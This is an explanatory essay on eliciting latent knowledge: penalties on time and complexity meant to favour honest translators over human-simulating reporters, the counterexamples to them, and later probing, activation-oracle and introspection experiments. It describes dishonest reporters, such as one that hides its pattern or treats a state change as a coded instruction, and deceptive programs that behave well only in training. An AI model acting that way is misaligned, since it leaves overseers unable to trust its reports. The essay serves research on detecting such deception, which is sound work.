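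However, the translator's advantage can never exceed the size of the simulator, which depends only on the human net, while the translator's own size has no obvious limit. To count the people in a room, the translator needs a fairly simple rule if the predictor tracks solid objects, a longer one if the predictor tracks molecules, and an even longer one if the predictor tracks atoms or fields. At some point the rule becomes more complex than the whole human net. Training a separate reporter for each question shortens the rule, but the rule still grows with the predictor.

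The simulator could be even smaller if the predictor already contains a model of people that the simulator can reuse. Christiano focused on this possibility in earlier work. The 2021 report sets it aside because a method that prevents this reuse would not stop the reporter from modelling people by itself.

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, the announcement of a contest for solutions, lists conditions that make the problem especially hard, including a severe mismatch between the two nets and a human net simpler than the predictor's. These are also the conditions under which a complexity penalty favours the simulator.

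### The case for charging time

A time penalty adds a ponder cost to the reporter's training loss, equal to the reporter's running time multiplied by a coefficient τ. The penalty can work only if the reporter's weights affect how long it runs, for example through a halting gate.

The simulator has to do inference in the human net even for one simple question, while the translator may only need to look up a few nodes. A time penalty does share a drawback with a complexity penalty, because the translator's search also gets longer as the predictor grows. But unlike storage, inference in a complicated world is never really finished, and a reporter that does more of it gets more answers right. The translator reuses the inference the predictor has already done to forecast the video. A larger predictor does more of this inference, so the simulator has to do more of its own to match the translator's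 accuracy.

This reuse is fairly easy because the translator only needs to read the predictor's results. Unlike those in Zhou and colleagues' looped transformers, the results don't have to support further computation in the predictor.

### When translation takes longer

The argument fails if the training questions need little inference. Suppose the simulator can do exact inference in the human net for every training question. Its running time then stays constant however large the predictor is. If the predictor has 10 trillion nodes, the translator may have to look at very many of them, and even a tiny operation on each can take longer than the simulator's entire computation.

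A small example with invented running times shows the effect. The translator reads 1% of the predictor's nodes and takes one unit of time for each. On easy questions, the simulator finishes in 1,000 units. On hard questions, it needs two units for every node in the predictor to match the translator's accuracy.

| Reporter | Predictor with 10,000 nodes | Predictor with 1,000,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
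| Translator | 100 | 10,000 |
| Simulator, easy questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Simulator, hard questions | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |

With the small predictor, the translator is faster than the simulator on both easy and hard questions. With the large one, the translator takes ten times as long on easy questions, so a time penalty selects the simulator if the training data contains only easy questions. The two take the same time on easy questions when the predictor has 100,000 nodes. On hard questions, the translator is 200 times as fast with either predictor, and the time it saves grows from 19,900 units with the small one to 1,990,000 with the large one.

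Real training data would probably mix easy and hard questions. Suppose the predictor is the large one, 10% of the questions are hard, and each wrong answer adds 1 to the loss for that question. There are now more than two reporters to consider. A hasty simulator does the quick inference on every question and gets the hard ones wrong. A thorough simulator spends extra time on the hard questions. A mixed reporter simulates on easy questions and translates only on hard ones.

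| Reporter | Average time | Wrong answers | Loss with τ = 0.000001 | Loss with τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 10,000 | 0% | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| Hasty simulator | 1,000 | 10% | 0.101 | 0.20 |
| Thorough simulator | 200,900 | 0% | 0.201 | 20.09 |
| Mixed reporter | 1,900 | 0% | 0.002 | 0.19 |

With the weaker penalty, the translator has a lower loss than both simulators, even if people mislabel a few per cent of the questions. The stronger penalty is not safer, because it gives the hasty simulator a lower loss than the translator. Getting a tenth of the questions wrong adds less to the loss than the time spent translating all of them.

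The mixed reporter does best in both columns, ignoring the time it needs to tell easy questions from hard ones. This is a problem because a scene with undetectable tampering may look just like an easy one, and the reporter would then simulate a human's answer. To address this kind of problem, Christiano and colleagues require both that translation saves time and that no other change to the simulator saves more.

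Christiano and colleagues would still count a mixed reporter as progress, since it contains a working translator. If people knew which other tricks the reporter used, they could search for a translator that does well in combination with those tricks, then discard the tricks. Because the tricks generally aren't known in advance, the proposal is for people, with AI assistance, to play the reporter's training game themselves and learn the translator and the tricks in a form they can separate. Christiano and colleagues thought it less likely than not that they could improve the penalties enough for typical bad reporters to contain a translator.

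The invented figures assume that translation time is proportional to the size of the predictor. A more detailed example in the 2021 report uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. To report an object, the translator has to match every cell in the object's pattern, so translation time grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The simulator's time grows more slowly, assuming that people's observations get coarser as the patterns get larger. If the predictor tracked whole objects itself, translation would be quick again, so a large predictor is not always slow to translate.

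### Are there questions that are hard enough?

A question is useful for training the reporter only if it is hard to answer from the video with human concepts, it is easy to answer from the predictor's results, and people know the right answer. Many inference problems are hard, but not all of them meet these conditions. Reading an encrypted message without the key, for example, is useless for training because the predictor can't read the message either, so the translator does no better than the simulator.

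Christiano and colleagues did not show how to collect such questions, but they could not rule out that a clever dataset would give the translator a large enough advantage. They found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones and left the search for such data as an open problem.

They also suggest making simulation slower by checking whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many inputs. In one example, a robber will take the diamond unless the system stops the theft. The predictor has learned that repeatedly reading one memory location can corrupt the camera. After such reading, it gives tampering a 49% chance and a real rescue of the diamond a 1% chance, so it predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. People see the memory being read but don't think it matters, and would give each event a 1% chance.

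Whenever the forecast shows a safe diamond, the simulator therefore treats tampering and a rescue as equally good explanations. Averaged over many forecasts, its answers give each a 25% chance, but almost never both together. Two unrelated events with these frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator's answers give 49% and 1%, and the two events coincide as often as expected by chance. Trainers could penalize answers in which the events overlap less often than that.

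A dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern. To do so, it must identify where people's expectations are wrong, and the obvious way is to run the predictor on many other inputs, which takes a lot of time. But a medium-sized model might reveal the same errors. If the human net has N nodes, the medium one 2N and the predictor a trillion times N, the reporter can use the medium model many times and still be faster than the translator. Christiano and colleagues consider this reply far from conclusive, but it shows that the checks reliably slow the simulator down only if cheating requires the full predictor.

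### Answering before the forecast is finished

Another penalty depends on how far the predictor has to run before the reporter can answer. The simulator needs the video, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can often answer much earlier. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long afterwards. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether a viewer will ever notice it.

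Christiano and colleagues consider letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's results to read, and penalizing it for all the computation used to produce those results. They compare this to attaching an answer head to every layer and preferring heads at earlier layers, and they mention adaptive computation time as another way to choose the layer. The penalty also has to cover the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat all of the predictor's work without penalty.

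But a predictor may work out what a person will believe before it works out what is true. For example, a robber might first tamper with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. If the predictor works out the tampering by layer 20 and the theft by layer 35 (these numbers are invented too), then at layer 20 it can't yet predict whether the theft will happen, but it can already predict that a viewer won't think the diamond is gone.

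A reporter can exploit this by answering "in the room" as soon as it is clear either that the diamond will stay there or that a person will believe it does. In the robber's case, this rule gives the wrong answer at layer 20, while the translator would give the right one at layer 35.

The rule is always right in the training scenes, because people's beliefs are correct there. It can also be faster. On a quiet night, the predictor might compute by layer 20 that the video will look normal, but only by layer 35 that the diamond is untouched. The rule then gives the same answer as the translator 15 layers earlier.

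This rule is a shortcut by the definition used here, and the penalty creates the reason to learn it. Without a penalty on later layers, also checking what a person will believe does nothing to lower a translator's loss. With the penalty, the rule has a lower loss than honest translation on every training scene in which what the person will believe is settled before what is true. A larger predictor makes this worse, because when each further result takes a lot of computation, even a long search for a reason to stop early can save more computation than it uses.

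The counterexample requires such scenes to occur in training and assumes that the predictor stays fixed. Training the predictor together with early reporters would probably change its layers, as happened in early-exit networks. The predictor might then work out what is true earlier or later relative to when it works out what the human believes.

### What the contest found

The contest ran in January and February 2022 and drew 197 proposals, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The Center, which had published the 2021 report, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample the Center had listed so far. The judges still found a new counterexample to each main family of proposals, though some of these counterexamples required more pessimistic assumptions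 about the predictor.

Several proposals limited how much of the predictor the reporter may read instead of how late it may read. If the reporter chooses what to read, the earlier problem returns, because working out what a person will believe may take fewer of the predictor's results than working out what is true. If engineers fix the set in advance, it may not include what the translator needs. The predictor could keep a list of claims about the world in an order that depends on which fact it detected first, so the position of a given claim would vary. Giving many reporters random parts of the predictor fails if simulation requires far fewer results than translation, because nearly every part that allows translation then also allows simulation.

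Other entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state so that a reporter could answer questions from it but could not reconstruct the video. In principle, the compressor could simulate a person and store only that person's conclusions. The most direct way to do this would require listing every possible world, which is far too slow. The Alignment Research Center concluded that the proposal makes a bad reporter's job harder, and that this counterexample works only if there is an approximation that needs little computation.

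One family of proposals starts with a small predictor, because small predictors are easy to translate. Engineers would train a series of predictors, each slightly larger than the last, and adapt the reporter a little each time. Updating the existing translator might then always be easier than replacing it with a simulator. But a growing predictor can start using a second forecasting method alongside the first, such as tracking whole objects in the Game of Life as well as cells. The translator then needs a new part, and adding a simulator instead may be simpler, which would again produce a mixed reporter.

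Another proposal would make honesty save the predictor time. The predictor would describe the situation in human terms to a second system that reasons as people do, then use that system's conclusions in its forecast. An honest description could save the predictor some work, while a human simulator would gain nothing because it has already done the human reasoning. The counterexample is a predictor that describes an imaginary world where a computer in the corner is running a calculation the predictor needs, and where the result affects what happens next. The second system works out the result, so the predictor gets useful work done with a description that has almost nothing to do with the vault.

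Abram Demski's proposal resembles activation patching. Researchers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the rest of the predictor, and check whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. A translator should pass, because the change would alter the predictor's later computations. But a dishonest reporter could check one fixed part of the state for such a change, treat it as a coded instruction, and simulate a person who believed the altered fact.

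Because no penalty is safe from counterexamples, Christiano and colleagues would in practice train many reporters with different data and different penalties, including penalties on time and on late results, and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter described tampering. Detecting tampering then requires only one of the penalties to produce a translator that reports it. They expected that, without further research, even this approach would fail for models large enough to run their own learning or planning processes.

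### How much does a predictor know?

The comparison of runtimes assumes that the predictor knows the answer, but it is not obvious what it means for a network to know something. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition, but one sign they look for is a feature of the predictor's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and helps lower the predictor's loss.

The difficulty of the problem depends on how broadly "know" is defined. In the broadest sense, the predictor knows everything that follows from its internal state, however long the derivation. A network that had stored an encrypted file would then know what the file contained, and no practical reporter could report all of its knowledge. A narrower definition would count only what a fairly short program can compute from the state in a reasonable time. A time penalty suits this definition because it discourages long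 derivations that do little for accuracy.

An even stricter requirement is that the predictor also represents that it has the information. This might be enough to detect deliberate deception, since a system that hides something presumably has to represent what it is hiding. But the requirement would miss facts that the predictor uses without representing that it has them.

The definition also affects how slow a translator can become. If the predictor's knowledge includes only what it uses in its forecasts, translation should not take much longer than the predictor's own computation, apart from the time needed to put the result into human terms. But even a translator that took 0.1% of the predictor's time could be far slower than the simulator, because the simulator's time on easy questions doesn't grow with the predictor.

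Many useful answers also go slightly beyond what the predictor uses. For example, the predictor may track the diamond and the robber's bag separately without working out whether the diamond is in the bag. The reporter then has to work this out itself, and across all possible questions there is no limit to how long such steps can take. Training a reporter for only a few important questions avoids this problem, but the counterexample with easy training questions applies even to a single question.

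### Does time pressure also discourage deception?

*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* applies a similar argument to whole programs that behave well in training to pursue other aims later. Such a program spends computation on planning and on checking whether training is over. This extra work does not improve its training performance, so a runtime penalty should favour an honest program that does the same task without it. The penalty has to apply to average computation, because a program under a hard cap could still plan deception on easy inputs, where it has steps to spare. Suggested ways to apply the penalty include pondering and early exits. The main objection is that the fastest program that fits the training data may be little more than a lookup table, which fails on new inputs. Testing on new inputs during training might rule this out, but a reader replied that such testing could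 simply select a table with a few more entries. A deceptive program that can store its plans would also avoid much of the penalty, because it would not have to work them out each time.

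## Do trained models report their internal states or imitate the people who labelled the data?

Christiano and colleagues compare hypothetical reporters, but researchers can test real models on questions where a model has information that contradicts its labeller's answers. How much researchers can learn about a time penalty from such an experiment depends on whether the answer requires the model's internal state, whether imitating the labeller was possible and took less computation than reporting, and whether anything limited the computation.

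### Models that are wrong only for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name Bob and to answer correctly when it contained Alice. If the rule were that Bob's sums are always one too high (an invented example), the model would have to label 14 + 23 = 37 true for Alice and false for Bob. Its output for Bob would then contradict the correct sum, which it can compute.

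The researchers trained linear probes on hidden states from Alice's easy questions, where the model's output matches the truth, so a probe could have learned to read either the truth or the output. They then tested the probes on Bob's harder questions, where the two differ. The models' own answers separated true statements from false ones much better for Alice than for Bob, and the best probes closed 75% of that gap.

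The probes' results depended heavily on the layer. Probes on early layers found little, those on middle layers usually matched the truth, and those on late layers sometimes matched the model's output instead.

The probes had access only to the hidden state, but they could still have imitated Bob, because his answer was readable in some late layers. Imitation would not have saved the probe any computation, since one weighted sum reads a false answer as quickly as a true one. If a penalty had also covered the layers below the probe, reading the true answer would have taken less computation, because the model works it out before Bob's answer. Christiano and colleagues worried about the reverse case, in which a predictor works out what a person will believe before it works out what is true. The order may depend on the kind of error. Bob's errors come from a rule that distorts the right answer,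 so the model has to compute the right answer first, but a person can be fooled by a video without ever having known the truth.

EleutherAI, a research group, later published another method for finding the true answers and tested it on the same models. Others studied models that conceal information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, and they recovered it by using carefully designed prompts and by examining hidden states. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second, honest persona inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of using a separate reader.

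### Strong students with weak teachers

Mallen and colleagues gave their probes correct labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when the labels contain mistakes that the trained model could have avoided. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. Their main measure is

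share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would also get 60%, so it would recover none of the gap.

The students came from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered close to none of it with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. When predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

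The students did copy the supervisor's errors. They often agreed with the supervisor at a higher rate than the supervisor was right, which can only happen if they share mistakes. For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 75% of the time, they make the same mistake in at least 15% of cases. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

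Burns and colleagues reduced the copying with an extra loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer differs from the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The extra term helped less, or even hurt, when the supervisor and student were close in size.

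Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students, although they had more capacity to learn them. Larger students do more computation per answer, so extra computation did not lead to more imitation here. But size also changes what a student knows from pretraining, and the experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of computation.

The loss did not penalize computation, and imitation may not have been the easy option. Pretraining had not prepared the students to predict a small model's mistakes, whereas a model that learns from human text learns a lot about what people believe. Burns and colleagues give this as one reason imitation may be harder to avoid when people are the supervisors. The students also answered each question directly from its text, so the experiment tests whether a model uses its own knowledge, not whether a reporter reads another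 network's state.

Later work has mostly confirmed the danger of fitting weak labels too closely. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the main limits come from the supervisor and the training objective, and that too much training makes the student overfit. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality and telling it the quality each time, so that people can later request the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that correct feedback during training can, in some circumstances, give an agent an incentive to answer honestly. That result does not apply to students of weak supervisors, because some of the feedback they receive is wrong.

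### Asking about another model's hidden states

An activation oracle comes closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues had in mind. It is a language model that receives another model's hidden states as part of its prompt and answers questions about them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the models under study. The prompt contains one placeholder for each hidden state. After the oracle's second layer, the placeholder's own state h becomes

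h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where v is the hidden state under study and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The scaling gives every inserted vector the same length as the state it joins, whichever layer it came from.

The training data had about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions that the other model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle received the states for a few tokens and had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them.

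An oracle can do well on much of this by reconstructing the text that the other model read and then answering as any reader would. This is called text inversion, and it resembles the human simulator's reliance on the forecast video. A convincing test therefore needs questions that a reader could not answer from the text.

Karvonen and colleagues built a test from 100 invented people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food. They fine-tuned a model on 500 short texts about each person, then gave it only the words "My name is" and a name. The oracle received the fine-tuned model's hidden states and had to name, for example, the person's favourite food. The oracle had been trained only on the original model, so it could not have learned these facts itself. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and an oracle for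 Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

These scores are low, but the internal states may not have contained much more information. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, yet did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. In a second test, with 20 models that each hinted at a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

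*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a neater control for text inversion, applied to a successor of the oracles. The researchers gave the same text to three copies of one model, each fine-tuned on a different secret word. The reader produced three different answers, which reconstructing the text could not explain.

So a trained reader can extract information that exists only inside another model. But these experiments didn't test whether it would report the truth or copy a labeller's mistakes, because the training answers came from known facts and actual text. The experiments also didn't limit the reader's computation. The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues were as large as the models they read and ran all their layers for every token.

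They also often guessed wrong and gave no sign of doubt, since their training never rewarded them for expressing it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) mentions a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

In their successors, natural language autoencoders, one network describes a hidden state in words and a second network rebuilds the state from the description (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The reward is higher when the rebuilt state is closer to the original. After an initial stage with example descriptions, training uses no human answers, so there is no labeller to imitate. Text inversion is still possible, because repeating the input may help the second network rebuild the state. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the method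 to the differences between the states of secret-keeping models and those of the original model, and recovered the secret word for most of the secret-keeping models.

### An oracle that has the word but does not say it

A reporter can fail without imitating anyone. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on the hidden states of each copy. One might expect the oracle that had trained on the "leaf" model to be the best at finding "leaf". It was the worst. For models that gave hints willingly and had trained only on the secret-word game, the oracles named the exact word this often:

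| Oracle trained on | Exact word named |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

With models that refused to discuss their secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

A linear probe could still identify the word inside the oracles that failed to output it. These oracles ranked the word about as highly as the ordinary oracle did in early layers, but much lower in later layers. Undoing their training in layers 18 to 23 restored more of the word's probability than undoing it anywhere else.

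Bersia and Gaintseva do not identify the cause. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because traces of it were present throughout training but never helped answer a question. Whatever the cause, the reporter did not report a result that was readable inside it, so a reporter that reads the predictor's state is not automatically a direct translator.

### Models that explain their own computations

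A model might not need a separate reader to report its internal states. The privileged access hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues call it, holds that a model can use internal information about itself that an observer of its behaviour cannot reliably recover. The usual test is to train two models on identical data about one of them. If privileged access exists, the model learning about itself should do better.

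Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran this test with Qwen3-8B as the model to be explained and Llama-3.1-8B as the other one. In one task, the models had to predict the outcome of activation patching. Qwen3-8B would complete a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers copied in a state from a sentence about Rome, and the question was whether and how its answer would change. In another, a multiple-choice question ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the models had to predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint. The researchers obtained the correct explanations by running each experiment, so imitating a human judge would not have helped. The figures are the share of explanations that were exactly right:

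| Task | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of patching | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Guessing from the input text cannot explain the difference, because both trained models saw the same text and the same training answers. But the result does not show how Qwen3-8B gained its advantage. It could have read some internal trace of the hint's influence, or it could have answered the question again as if the hint were absent and reported the result. Llama could do the second less accurately because it would often choose a different answer. An accuracy score cannot distinguish this kind of recomputation from reuse of an internal representation.

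Closely related models also share the advantage. In a third task, models described which inputs activate a given direction in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, and its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained a map from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states to those of the 70B model. Some of what looks like self-knowledge may therefore come from having similar hidden states.

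*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies the idea to misbehaviour. The researchers added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares nearly everything with the ordinary assistant, including its hidden states, but learns to answer questions about the assistant in the third person. Half of the questions in the first training set were about what the assistant would do with a prompt, and the answers came from five actual responses. The other half were about a trait that a concealed instruction had given the assistant. Because the researchers checked the answers against behaviour or a known instruction, the training did not reward pleasant but false accounts.

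They then tested the observer on kinds of misbehaviour that were not in its training, such as changing a moral judgement to please the user or claiming to have run code. The score is the chance that the observer rates a random case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a random innocent case, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| A different, more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
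| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The last two rows test privileged access, and the gap between them is large but may be somewhat misleading. Both models did worse than a model without this training that just read the transcript, so the training seems to have suited them badly. The fairest estimate of what access to the assistant's states adds may be closer to 0.08 than to 0.22. The observer's training also changed the assistant, since the assistant scored 0.892 when asked directly afterwards.

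Other tests have found no advantage in self-prediction. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour and the other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models guessed their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they guessed other models'. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers help to predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models, even stronger models.

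The results probably disagree partly because the questions differ. An outsider given many examples of a model's behaviour may learn all there is to know about how it responds to ordinary prompts, but would struggle to guess the effect of swapping a hidden state. This doesn't explain every result, since the hint task also concerns behaviour and showed a large advantage. These experiments test access, and their training answers were correct by construction, so they do not show what the same models would say if their labellers had been systematically wrong.

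### Has anyone limited the reporter?

Literature searches in late 2026 turned up no experiment that varied a reporter's depth, size or running time and measured whether it became more honest, though a few experiments come close. The searches did not cover studies of how the length of a model's reasoning affects its honesty.

Two studies varied the size of the reader, the network that puts hidden states into words. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tested readers with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B. Going from 0.6 to 4 billion improved most scores, 8 billion was not consistently better than 4, and 14 billion was usually best. Reader size affected scores on specific facts but had little effect on broad classifications. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), accuracy rose steadily up to 24 billion weights, but larger readers also memorised the training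 texts more readily.

These results suggest that a limit on size would make a translator lose detail before it lost the ability to answer a simple question. They do not show that the limit would put a simulator at a disadvantage, because no simulator was compared with the translator. The number of weights is also only a rough proxy for running time.

The closest result on running time comes from the observer, which scored 0.907 when it answered at once and 0.823 when it reasoned first. The researchers think most of this gap comes from a difference in measurement, so it is weak evidence for a shorter running time. Without reasoning, they used the exact probability that the observer gave to each answer. With reasoning, they used a single percentage that it wrote down, which is a coarser measure. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from about 600 to 1,700 tokens while the score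 with reasoning rose from 0.719 to 0.823, so in that case longer reasoning accompanied better answers.

In the oracles that suppressed a secret word, the suppression grew in later layers, so a shallower oracle might have named the word. But it might not have learned to answer questions at all. Undoing the training of the last layers did not consistently help, though that is different from removing them.

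One could object that the experiment has in effect been done, because using a linear probe is an extreme runtime limit. The probe computes one weighted sum, which is too little computation to simulate a person, and its answers to Bob's questions were mostly true. If the smallest possible reporter is honest, a time penalty that pushes reporters towards that size should help make them honest.

The probe gave the truth because the experimenters took its labels from Alice's questions and had it read a middle layer, not because it was small. An equally small probe on a late layer sometimes gave Bob's answer, because the model had already computed that answer and the probe only had to read it. A reporter trained under a time penalty could also save time by reading off a human's likely answer, if its predictor already contained a model of human judgement. The reporter would also have to find the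 right layer itself, and pressure to read as early as possible could push it to layers before the middle ones, where the probes found little.

A direct test would let training determine which layers the reporter reads and how long it computes, with no limit on either but a penalty for each step of computation. The labeller would be right on easy questions and wrong on some hard ones where the researchers know the truth. The researchers would vary the penalty between runs and measure how often the reporter gave the labeller's wrong answer on hard questions it had not trained on.
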